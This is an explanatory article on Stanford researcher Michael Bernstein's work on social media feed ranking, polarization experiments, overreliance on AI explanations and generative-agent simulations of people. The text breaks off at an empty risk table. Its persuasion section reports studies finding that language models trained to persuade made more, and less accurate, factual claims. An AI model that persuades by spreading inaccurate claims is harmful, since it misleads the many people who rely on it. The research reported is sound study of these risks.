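# Michael Bernstein's public views on human-centered AI and its societal risks

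## Who Michael Bernstein is and what he means by designing AI around people

Michael Bernstein is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). His field is human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers and how to build computers that suit them. He specializes in software that people use to interact with each other, such as social media, online communities and marketplaces for remote work. In talks and articles, he argues that designers of AI systems should consider how those systems affect groups and society, as well as whether they serve the individual user.

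That position belongs to human-centered AI, a wider approach shared by many researchers, who judge an AI system by its effects on users, communities and society as well as by its accuracy. Bernstein brings to it long experience with social platforms and a conviction that much of what AI designers need already exists in the social sciences.

### From crowd work to simulated people

Bernstein earned a bachelor's degree at Stanford in 2006 and a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 2012, according to his official Stanford University profile, *Michael Bernstein*. A business directory entry, The Org's *Michael Bernstein*, also lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook Data Science in 2012, before he joined the Stanford faculty in January 2013.

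Bernstein's early research dealt with crowd work, in which many people, mostly strangers, each do a small piece of a larger job over the internet. He discussed it on Russ Altman's radio show when he was an assistant professor. The episode notes, The Future of Everything's *Michael Bernstein*, mention reviewers who screen photos and video before they reach a newsfeed, and pieceworkers who caption images. They also list the questions he was asking at the time: how to organize such crowds, what the ethics of gig work are, and who should be answering these questions.

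The book *Flash Teams* (2025), which he wrote with the Stanford management scholar Melissa Valentine, grew out of the same interest. A flash team is a group of experts, often scattered around the world, who meet through an online platform for one project and then disband. In a 2025 Stanford HAI interview about the book, Bernstein said the idea combines software that finds and onboards people with new management, since the leader has to coordinate workers who may never have met. He also reported that although roles in these teams turned over quickly, people often stayed and moved between roles.

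Asked about the downsides, Valentine said that employers could use flash teams in exploitative or coercive ways. Bernstein answered that "Bad managers are bad managers" and said that a manager who makes no effort to understand and support workers will harm them. This is surely true, but it is a little at odds with the rest of his thinking. In his winter 2025 lecture slides, *Design and Society*, he traces the harm gig workers suffer to how companies build the marketplaces: livelihoods that depend on five-star ratings, confusing pricing rules, few chances for career advancement, and a design that serves the customer and keeps the worker out of sight. If that is right, a well-meaning manager on a badly designed platform can still do damage. Bernstein did add in the interview that the book explains how to create conditions in which workers would prefer flash teams to their traditional work.

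Bernstein's latest venture is Simile, a company he co-founded that sells AI simulations of people for businesses to survey. It raised $200 million in July 2026, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). The software directory Toolradar lists him as its chief product officer. In July 2026, he wrote on his homepage that he was on leave from Stanford "until Fall 2026", with no teaching or academic service, but was still advising his research group. An August 2026 article on his feed research, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), still listed him as a Stanford professor and HAI senior fellow. He held both titles throughout the leave, so they don't show whether he has gone back to teaching. As of early December 2026, his return is unconfirmed.

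### The basic terms

Social computing is the study and design of software through which people interact. In his *Social Computing* course slides, Bernstein defines these systems as "computational systems that mediate social interactions", and his examples include Facebook, Wikipedia, email, Uber and Venmo. The breadth of this definition matters because a payment app or a scheduling tool also affects how people interact, even if nobody thinks of it as social media.

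A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and take on a described role. Bernstein uses these models to rate posts in his research on social media, for instance for support of political violence, and to play the part of a person in his research on simulation.

Feed ranking is the AI process that decides which posts a social media user sees first. It runs largely on engagement signals, which are recorded actions such as a click, a like, a reply or a share, and which a platform uses to predict what a user wants. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, a 2023 journal commentary, explain the mechanism. For each post, separate models estimate the probability of each of several actions: that this user will reply, will repost, will open the author's profile, will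 mark the post as uninteresting. The platform then combines the estimates into one score, in the simplest case by a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Posts with high scores go to the top.

The weights a platform gives to replies and likes can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a platform counts a reply as worth ten likes. A post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.6, while a post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores 0.5. The first post ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the second. If the platform weighted replies and likes equally, the second would rank higher. In Bernstein's vocabulary, the ranking is a piece of design because somebody chose the weights.

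Bernstein and colleagues point out that platforms don't optimize only for engagement. Companies also survey users about particular posts, push down material that people click on but dislike, and remove content that breaks their rules. But the researchers object that most of these additions still concern the individual user's experience, and that platforms judge any change to the ranking chiefly by usage figures, such as how many people open the app each day.

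### "We shape our buildings"

Bernstein's starting premise is a line from Winston Churchill that he quotes on his homepage, in his lectures and in his articles: "We shape our buildings; thereafter they shape us." He applies it to platforms, writing in his research statement, "By changing these computing platforms, we change human behavior."

In his lectures, Bernstein qualifies the premise in two ways that make it more defensible than the slogan. First, no one can opt out, because every social system has a design. He tells his students, "If you don't design, you default", and says the results are often far worse. A company that declines to set norms for its users has therefore still made a choice. Second, designers cannot force good behavior or rule out bad behavior. In *Wrap-up*, the closing lecture of the same course, Bernstein credits designs with "substantial — but not complete — influence"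 over what people do.

A small design choice from his teaching, whether a music site should show how often each song has been downloaded, illustrates both the influence of design and its limits. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006. They built a site with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited about 14,000 participants from an online forum for teenagers. They randomly assigned participants to see the download counts or not. They also split those who saw the counts into eight separate "worlds", each with its own tally starting from zero, so that they could compare which songs became hits in each.

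Showing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable. Popular songs pulled further ahead, but which songs became popular varied from world to world. Bernstein reports that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. He attributes this to social proof, the habit of copying others when we are unsure what to do.

Because chance alone decided who saw the counts, the experiment is good evidence that the display itself caused the difference. It covered only one music site with a young audience, and applying the result to a political feed is an analogy. An ordinary user study would ask individual users whether the download count is clear and helpful, and the count would probably pass. That study could not reveal the inequality, because it exists only across the population.

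This reasoning underlies a conclusion Bernstein drew in a September 2024 talk at Johns Hopkins University, which Tiwari (2024) covered for the student newspaper in *A "more human" AI*. He said that every system makes assumptions about how design will shape behavior, so designers need to think about "moving beyond user studies" and also look into second-order and third-order effects. In ordinary usage, a first-order effect is what a user does with a feature, here picking a song that others have picked. The second-order effect is what follows when everyone does so, here a few runaway hits chosen partly by luck. A third-order effect would come from people adapting to that. For example, a band's promoter would have good reason to fake the first hundred downloads. A later experiment that Bernstein also teaches suggests this could well work. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly raised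 the initial scores of items on a content-sharing site, and the final scores came out inflated.

"We often fail to foresee the consequences of our social computing designs," Bernstein writes. Facebook, for example, adjusted its feed to encourage conversation between friends and, as Bernstein and colleagues recount, ended up increasing the spread of misinformation. Asking designers to consider group effects is therefore useful only if they have some way to discover those effects before a launch or soon after it. Much of Bernstein's research tries to give them one, by borrowing tested measures from the social sciences and by simulating how people would react.

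### User, community, society

Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) describes a tidier scheme for addressing the same concern, presented at a conference in November 2022. James Landay, a computer scientist who was then the institute's vice director, proposed that designers analyze an AI system at three levels. Landay has led the institute since a merger in 2026. Bernstein spoke at the same conference, but on a different subject.

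Landay's example was the self-driving car. At the user level, designers decide what to show on the console based on what the person in the car needs and can manage. The community is everyone else on the road, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and the technology has to work with them from the start. At the societal level, designers have to ask transportation experts how the cars would affect the wider system. Landay cited a Texas study whose researchers predicted more congestion because people would move farther from work. He asked whether, if so, public transportation would be a better use of the money.

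The example is useful because a car could pass at the first two levels, keeping its passengers comfortable and cyclists safe, and still fail at the third by making the city more congested and worse to live in. Such congestion is also the kind of effect that Bernstein says user studies miss. The Texas result was a forecast, though, and a car company has little reason to ask Landay's closing question, since one possible answer is to build fewer cars.

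Designers in human-computer interaction are told to care about people, and in his lectures Bernstein asks "which people?", a question that the three levels leave open. He says traditional user-centered design "does not have any explicit theory of power". "The community" is rarely one group with one interest. He cites an audit of an algorithm that scored patients' health risks, which found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spends less on Black patients. An average over all patients could look acceptable despite this disparity.

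He includes his own field in the criticism. An undated Computer History Museum web page about his work includes the statement that social computing "faces a reckoning" because "we are implicated" in creating systems that "now amplify societal ills". This is a striking admission from someone who builds such systems, but it is collective and mentions no specific platform or decision that he would now take back. The museum's text is unsigned and mostly refers to him as "Michael", so the "we" probably comes from something he wrote or said, but nothing on the page confirms it.

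### How far to trust the record

That uncertainty is typical, because public sources for Bernstein's views vary in reliability. His homepage and lecture slides are the most reliable guide to what he thinks, since he alone wrote them. But slides are terse, and a teacher may present a position so that students will argue with it.

The record of his talks is mostly secondhand. Abstracts are written in advance, so they show what a speaker planned to cover. Press reports can preserve good quotations, but their paraphrases need checking. Tiwari's direct quotations, for example, are better evidence than the surrounding paraphrase, which presents jury learning, a method that predicts how chosen kinds of people would judge a case, as a new model of behavior for simulated people. Stanford HAI had reported the method two years earlier as a way to improve content moderation.

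The quotations in Stanford HAI's news articles are recent and probably accurate, but the institute is writing about its own senior fellow. It also partly funded the research covered in its August 2026 article, which quotes only two people, both researchers on the study. The article is a fair source for Bernstein's interpretation of his results, but not for objections to them.

The co-authored papers are the strongest evidence on matters of fact, because they describe methods that others can check, but they are weaker evidence of his personal opinions. The 2023 commentary on social media has thirteen authors, including a law professor, a psychologist and several communication scholars. A shorter version for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), uses the phrase "colleagues and I" but still lists all thirteen, so the claims in both texts are the group's.

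Dates also matter, at least for his statements about simulating people. Simile was about a year old in July 2026, so he gave the 2024 talk before the company existed. Since its founding, he has spoken on the subject as a co-founder with a product to sell.

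## How feeds and tailored messages can manipulate people

Bernstein makes his fullest case against today's feeds in the 2023 commentary on social media algorithms and its shorter Stanford HAI version. The argument has five steps:

1. No feed is neutral.
2. The signals that platforms use now encode individual values.
3. An algorithm cannot protect a value that it does not model.
4. Social scientists already know how to measure many of the values that matter to a society.
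5. Engineers can therefore build those measures into a feed and optimize for them directly.

The claim that no feed ranking is neutral is hard to dispute, because any ranking puts something first. Bernstein and colleagues define values broadly, as beliefs about which end states are desirable, so a rule that favors widely viewed posts already reflects a value. Even a chronological feed favors people who post a lot.

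The individual values they find in current systems are personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Engagement can fail to serve even these values. The group notes that Americans prefer positive emotions and mostly post positive things, yet they are more influenced by other people's anger, disgust and fear, and more likely to share content expressing those emotions.

The step about modeling is the weakest in the argument. In the HAI version, the algorithm "has no way to reason about societies", which is true, but a feed can still protect a value by accident, as a chronological feed did in one of the group's own experiments. A safer claim is that a platform can't tell when it is damaging a value it doesn't measure. Even measuring may not be enough. Bernstein and colleagues recall that Facebook tried pushing down posts that its users considered "bad for the world", then canceled the change because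 people used Facebook less. They blame many of the platforms' problems on a failure of imagination, but in this case Facebook had already imagined and built an alternative.

The last two steps rest on decades of work by social scientists, who have turned vague ideas into questionnaires and codebooks (written rules that help different people label the same material the same way). Bernstein and colleagues argue that these are now precise enough for a large language model to follow. The approach takes its name from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023), a paper Bernstein co-wrote. A societal objective function is a measure of a social value, taken from social science, that an algorithm optimizes directly. It could be added to the ranking formula given earlier as the term −λs, where s is the post's score for, say,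 antidemocratic attitudes, and λ is the weight the platform gives that score. There is a separate dispute about who should choose s and λ.

### Scoring a post for partisan violence

The method has four steps: find an established measure, turn it into instructions for a model, check the model against human raters, and use its scores in the ranking. Jia and colleagues began with a measure of antidemocratic attitudes from a political science study of 32,059 people. The measure has eight parts: partisan animosity (hostile feelings toward supporters of the opposing party), reluctance to mix with those supporters, distrust of people in general, resistance to cooperation between the parties, doubt about facts that favor the other side, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices, and support for candidates who engage in them.

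For partisan violence, the model looks for three things in a post: support for such violence (A), partisan name-calling (B1), and emotion or exaggeration (B2). A post with none of them gets a 1. A post without A but with B1 or B2 gets a 2, and a post with all three gets a 3. Here are the rules applied to an invented post and two variations on it:

| Invented post | A | B1 | B2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
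| "The crooks in the other party are destroying everything! Let's go to their homes tonight and scare them." | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| "The crooks in the other party are destroying everything!" | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| "If the other party wins, our side would be right to use force." | Yes | No | No | None given |

The last post is the calmest and arguably the most alarming, but the rules give no rating for it, so the model has to rate it without guidance. The middle post gets a 2 for support for violence, although it doesn't support any. Name-calling and exaggeration also count toward at least two other parts of the measure, so a single insult raises the total several times, and a high total partly reflects rudeness.

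Comparing the model's ratings with human ratings can't expose this flaw, because the human raters used the same coding scheme. The comparison can show whether GPT-4, the model Jia and colleagues used, applied the scheme as people did. On 200 posts set aside for the test, GPT-4 matched the human rating for partisan violence 90% of the time. Ranking the posts by the sum of all eight ratings also produced a similar order for GPT-4 and the human raters (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be identical).

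It did much worse on support for undemocratic practices, with 72.5% accuracy. The human raters had given about 99% of posts the lowest rating there, so a program that always answered "1" would have been about 99% accurate. Jia and colleagues reply that such a rare category hardly affects the overall order. That is a fair point about the order, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to catch the rare post that attacks elections.

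### Experiments with reranked feeds

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to seven conditions. Six groups read 60 real political Facebook posts on a mock site called PolitiFeed, which ranked or treated the posts differently for each group. The seventh group saw no feed. At this stage, the researchers used ratings made by hand. Participants then rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the scale to measure animosity.

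Compared with a feed that put the most popular posts first, animosity was 5.0 points lower when the researchers moved antidemocratic posts to the bottom and 4.5 points lower when they replaced those posts with pro-democratic ones. These effects are small, a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation. Content warnings made no significant difference, and no feed changed people's support for undemocratic practices.

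However, people who saw the chronological feed scored 4.8 points lower than those who saw the popularity feed, and people who saw no feed scored 8.1 points lower. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ranking political posts by popularity, but not evidence that a feed must model democratic values to do better. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their feed tied with the chronological one, but they reply that platforms may want to keep curating and that their method allows this with less animosity.

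In June 2023, they repeated the test on 558 new participants, this time with GPT-4's scores and without a chronological group. Animosity was 5.5 points lower than with the popularity feed, about the same reduction as with the hand ratings. In both experiments, the benefit appeared mainly among weak partisans.

In Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), Jia called the engagement results "exciting news for industry" because people spent as long on the reranked feeds as on the popularity feed. That was premature, since the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts, which made time on the page weak evidence of whether people would choose to come back.

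A stronger test took place on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Bernstein was the senior author of the resulting paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The team built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked political posts for the same eight attitudes and flagged any that expressed at least four. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

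The experiment lasted ten days, with feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. Among 727 of them, the researchers moved flagged posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group and left the others' feeds alone. Among the other 529, they added flagged posts to the treated group's feeds. In the preprint, people who saw fewer such posts were 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Northeastern Global News reports the *Science* results as about two degrees in each direction.

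Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. But both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness, about four to five points on a 100-point scale, appeared only in short surveys inside the feed and were gone by the final survey. The experiment is still the best evidence in Bernstein's work that what a feed amplifies can change how people feel about their political opponents, because it used random assignment on people's real feeds.

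The study is weaker evidence that platforms could reduce this exposure without losing engagement. The researchers found no significant change in engagement and think any effect would be small. But people in the reduced-exposure group reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Those gaps would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real, and a study of this size can't rule them out.

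### An experiment with X's own algorithm

An independent team got a different result when it tested X's algorithm as a whole. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations on policy priorities, 0.08 on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 0.12 on the war in Ukraine. It had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one). Switching the algorithm off changed none of these outcomes.

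The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Piccardi and colleagues kept everyone on X's algorithmic feed and changed only where hostile posts appeared in it. Gauthier and colleagues compared the whole algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and the two differed in many ways. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists, more entertainment, and far fewer posts from news organizations. Hostile posts may well make people colder toward the other party even if the algorithm as a whole, compared with a chronological feed, does not.

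The field experiment Bernstein worked on shows that hostile posts matter, but not that X's algorithm has made Americans more hostile than a chronological feed would have. The best test of that question found no such effect.

The opinion shift also poses a problem for a feed designed only to reduce animosity. A polite post arguing that immigration should be the top priority would pass the filter, however often the algorithm promoted it. This supports the idea that an algorithm tends to protect only what its designers measure. Fixing the feed later may not work either. Gauthier and colleagues found that people exposed to the algorithm began following conservative activists. They attribute the lack of change after switching it off to users keeping the accounts they already followed, but they can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed react differently.

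### Can a feed improve several values at once?

In the HAI article, Bernstein and his co-authors call the trade-off between free speech and societal values a "pretense". They say that models can improve several values at once by pushing out what economists call the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of best available compromises, where a feed can do better on one value only by doing worse on another. But they also warn that embedding some societal values "will inevitably undermine other values".

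Both statements can be true if today's feeds fall short of the frontier, because designers could then improve them on several values before having to trade one against another. PolitiFeed offers some support for this. Compared with the popularity feed, the feed that replaced antidemocratic posts left both Democrats and Republicans more satisfied and produced less animosity, though participants read a mock site for only a few minutes.

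Jia and colleagues also asked participants whether the platform had threatened their freedom of expression, manipulated them, pressured them or made decisions for them. Downranking and replacing posts did not raise these concerns, but content warnings did, by 0.57 to 0.77 standard deviations compared with the other feeds. One difference is that readers could see the warnings but had no easy way to know that a post had been moved down or replaced, and people are unlikely to object to an intervention they don't notice. In the field experiment on X, too, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

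The researchers also put these questions to readers, but any loss of free speech falls mainly on the people whose posts are moved down the feed. Jia told Northeastern Global News that, because of possible censorship concerns, the team removed no posts in the X experiment, and a participant who scrolled far enough would have found every one. But the treatment cut exposure to flagged political posts by about 91%, which for the people who wrote them is not very different from removal. Jia and colleagues point out that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. So far, the experiments support a gain in warmth and, on the mock site, in satisfaction, but none of them measured any loss to the people who wrote the posts.

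### Feeds built on users' own values

Bernstein has more recently studied whether feeds match what each user cares about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), on which Bernstein was senior author, reports a study of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 values such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. The researchers compared the answers with the values expressed in two feeds, one drawn from the accounts participants followed and one chosen by X's algorithm.

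Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. In August 2026, Stanford HAI attributed this to users being "more likely to engage with content they disagree with". The paper's finding, as quoted and explained in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), is narrower. Epstein found the meaningful mismatch in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. HAI also described the users as randomly selected, but the researchers recruited people willing to install a browser extension and matched them to quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship.

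In the proposed loop, a user replies angrily to a post, X's algorithm treats the reply as interest, and the user sees more such posts. Bernstein says we engage "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it", and that platforms misread both as a desire for more. The study was observational, so it could not prove the loop by itself, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, backed up an important part of it, writing that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of that content. He added that X had since given replies to friends' posts much more weight, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the study describes a problem that X has since reduced.

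The loop may not explain the whole mismatch, which was stronger for Democrats. In an article carried by the South African site Stuff, the researchers reported that X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. Gauthier and colleagues had already found a conservative tilt in 2023. A liberal user could therefore get a badly matched feed without replying to anyone. Epstein told 404 Media this was possible but declined to choose between the explanations.

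One remedy is to let users set the weights themselves. Bernstein and his colleagues tested this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao et al., 2026). They used a language model to label posts for the 19 values, then ranked each participant's own X feed by how much that person wanted of each value. In one experiment, 141 people set their weights through a questionnaire, and in the other, 250 people adjusted sliders and watched the feed change. Participants then had to say which of two unlabeled feeds used their weights and which was X's original.

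Participants recognized the feed reordered around their values 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% when several were, according to the project page for Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%, so people can recognize such a feed, but nearly four in ten answers were wrong in the more realistic setting with several values. The new order also had almost nothing in common with X's, with an average correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues present this as proof that current algorithms don't reflect users' desired values, which is too strong, since a random shuffle would also correlate at about zero. The recognition test also didn't measure whether using the feed would be good for participants or for anyone else.

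Such feeds could become echo chambers. Epstein raised this concern himself, telling 404 Media that a feed containing only posts aligned with a user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". There is some evidence for it in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The study found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile political posts that users did not prefer. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but also risked reinforcing echo chambers.

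Bernstein told Stanford HAI that feeds shouldn't favor confrontation, "nor should they obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". This goal is sensible, but personal sliders don't achieve it, because a user can turn down everything uncomfortable. The feed in the *Science* experiment comes closer. It pushed down hostile posts whichever party they favored and left civil disagreement in place. Bernstein's older proposal, to rank by a societal value, therefore addresses the concern about echo chambers better than his newer one, though users lose some control over what they see.

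### Tailored persuasion

Generative AI can write a new message for one particular person, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. Bernstein seems to consider this tailored persuasion a serious danger, but the evidence is a single sentence in Tiwari's report of his 2024 talk. Tiwari lists deepfakes, misinformation and finally tailored persuasion as dangers of the technology, then adds "which in Bernstein's opinion, is one of the biggest risks". The singular verb suggests that Bernstein meant tailored persuasion, but the clause could also cover the whole list. The sentence is Tiwari's paraphrase and includes none of Bernstein's reasons.

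Later experiments partly support the warning, but their results on tailoring are mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties when it had those facts, but it did not significantly outperform them otherwise.

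Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), ran much larger experiments, with almost 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalization made little difference. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, largely because the models made more factual claims. The same techniques made those claims less accurate. On this evidence, Bernstein was right to worry about persuasion, but a persuasive model can mislead many people with the same false claims, without tailoring its messages to any of them.

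## Overreliance on AI answers and on simulated people

False claims from a language model do less harm when people check them, but people often don't. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer even when it is wrong. Bernstein has studied it when a person trusts an AI's answer without checking it, and when a researcher or company questions simulated people and never real ones.

### When people bother to check

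Many researchers hoped that people would catch more of an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers. In most experiments, explanations made no difference or led people to accept even more wrong answers. Some researchers blamed mental shortcuts that people can't avoid. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a paper Bernstein co-wrote, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple way to write the idea is that a person checks when

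c < p × b

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and b is the benefit of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Suppose an AI errs on one puzzle in five. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, a check that catches every error is worth 10 cents on average. If it pays one cent, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

The researchers tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, left, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

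| Study | What varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | 340 | Highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | Highlighted route or written directions | 340 | Written directions led to more overreliance than highlighting |
| 3 | How obvious the AI's error was | 286 | Overreliance fell to 0% when the route changed color after crossing a wall |
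| 4 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up for the AI's help | 76 | People valued explanations more when mazes were harder and explanations simpler |

The group sizes add up to more than 731 because the second and third studies reused data from earlier participants. The 0% result comes from only 15 people.

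Written directions failed at every maze size, since following them took about as much work as solving the maze. Highlighting failed in the small mazes, as the researchers expected, but also in the medium ones, where they had predicted it would help. They suggest the medium mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but unless someone measures the effort beforehand, it is easy to use the account to explain a failed prediction afterward.

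A maze is also an unusually good case for explanations, because anyone can see a line crossing a wall. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in their review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), argue that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. Their argument agrees with the cost-benefit account but gives much less reason for optimism. Helena Vasconcelos, lead author of the maze study, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers had few explanations that were much easier to check than the task itself, adding, "Maybe we need to build some."

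Experiments with language models suggest that the account is incomplete. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

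Sources and visible contradictions make errors easier to find, so their benefit fits the cost-benefit account. The effect of fluent prose fits less well. A chatbot's explanation can persuade people without helping them check the answer, whereas written maze directions were useless but didn't make people more trusting.

Better AI could also make overreliance worse. If the chance of an error falls from one in five to one in a hundred, the expected value of checking a 50-cent answer falls from ten cents to half a cent, so people have good reason to let the remaining errors through. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy near 80%, so they didn't test this.

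### From Smallville to 1,052 real people

A generative agent is a software character that uses a language model to simulate a person's attitudes or behavior. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), with Bernstein as senior author, describes a simulation of 25 such agents in Smallville, a game town modeled on The Sims. The software kept a log of everything each agent observed and retrieved entries that were recent, important and relevant to the moment. The model periodically drew broader conclusions from the log, called reflections, and stored them there too. It also planned each agent's day and changed the plan in response to events.

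The researchers asked an agent called Maria what to give her friend Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflection, she couldn't suggest anything despite her many conversations with him, but with it she suggested something to do with composing music.

The researchers also gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the twelve she had invited came. Four others had said they were interested but never planned to go, as real people might. The agents were less realistic in how agreeable they were. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion and gradually took on other agents' interests.

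Smallville showed that agents could be believable, but a believable agent need not match any actual person. Park, Zou and colleagues tested how closely agents match real people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and several economic games, and repeated them two weeks later.

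The second round matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. Normalized accuracy accounts for this by dividing how often an agent matches a person's answers by how often the person matches their own. The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its 2026 revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives these raw averages for the General Social Survey. The last column shows each average divided by 79.5%.

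| Source of the predicted answers | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The well-known 85% figure comes from the original version and is also normalized. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Interactive Simulacra of Human Attitudes and Behavior*, Bernstein correctly says that the agents replicated people 85% as well as people replicated themselves. Tiwari and several other journalists instead reported that agents matched people's responses about 85% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, points out that 85% is not a raw agreement rate. In the revised data, an agent that matched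 85% of the answers would have predicted participants better than their own earlier answers did.

Even the correct figure sounds more impressive than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A fairer measure is how much the interview improves on that guess. It raises raw accuracy from 59.3% to 69.4%, half the distance to the 79.5% at which people match their own earlier answers. That is a real achievement, and demographic facts alone barely improve on the guess, but the agent is still far from being a copy of the person.

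The agents did worse in games played for money, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with or entrust to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, interview-based agents missed people's choices by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. Agents given only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues attribute the agents' errors to choosing too rationally, maximizing their earnings more than people do. Interviews may capture what people say they value but not how they act when generosity costs them money.

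The agents also overestimated the size of effects in social science experiments. Across five studies, the median overestimate was a factor of 4.9 for agents with both interviews and survey answers. These agents ranked the effects in nearly the right order, so they may help a researcher choose which idea to test first. But a researcher who used them to decide how many people to recruit would recruit too few.

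### Risks and the safeguards proposed for them

Bernstein and his co-authors set out most of the dangers in the Smallville paper, and he repeated several in his 2024 talk. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief he co-wrote, also describes risks to the people whose interviews the agents use.

| Risk | Raised in | Proposed safeguard |
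|---|---|---|
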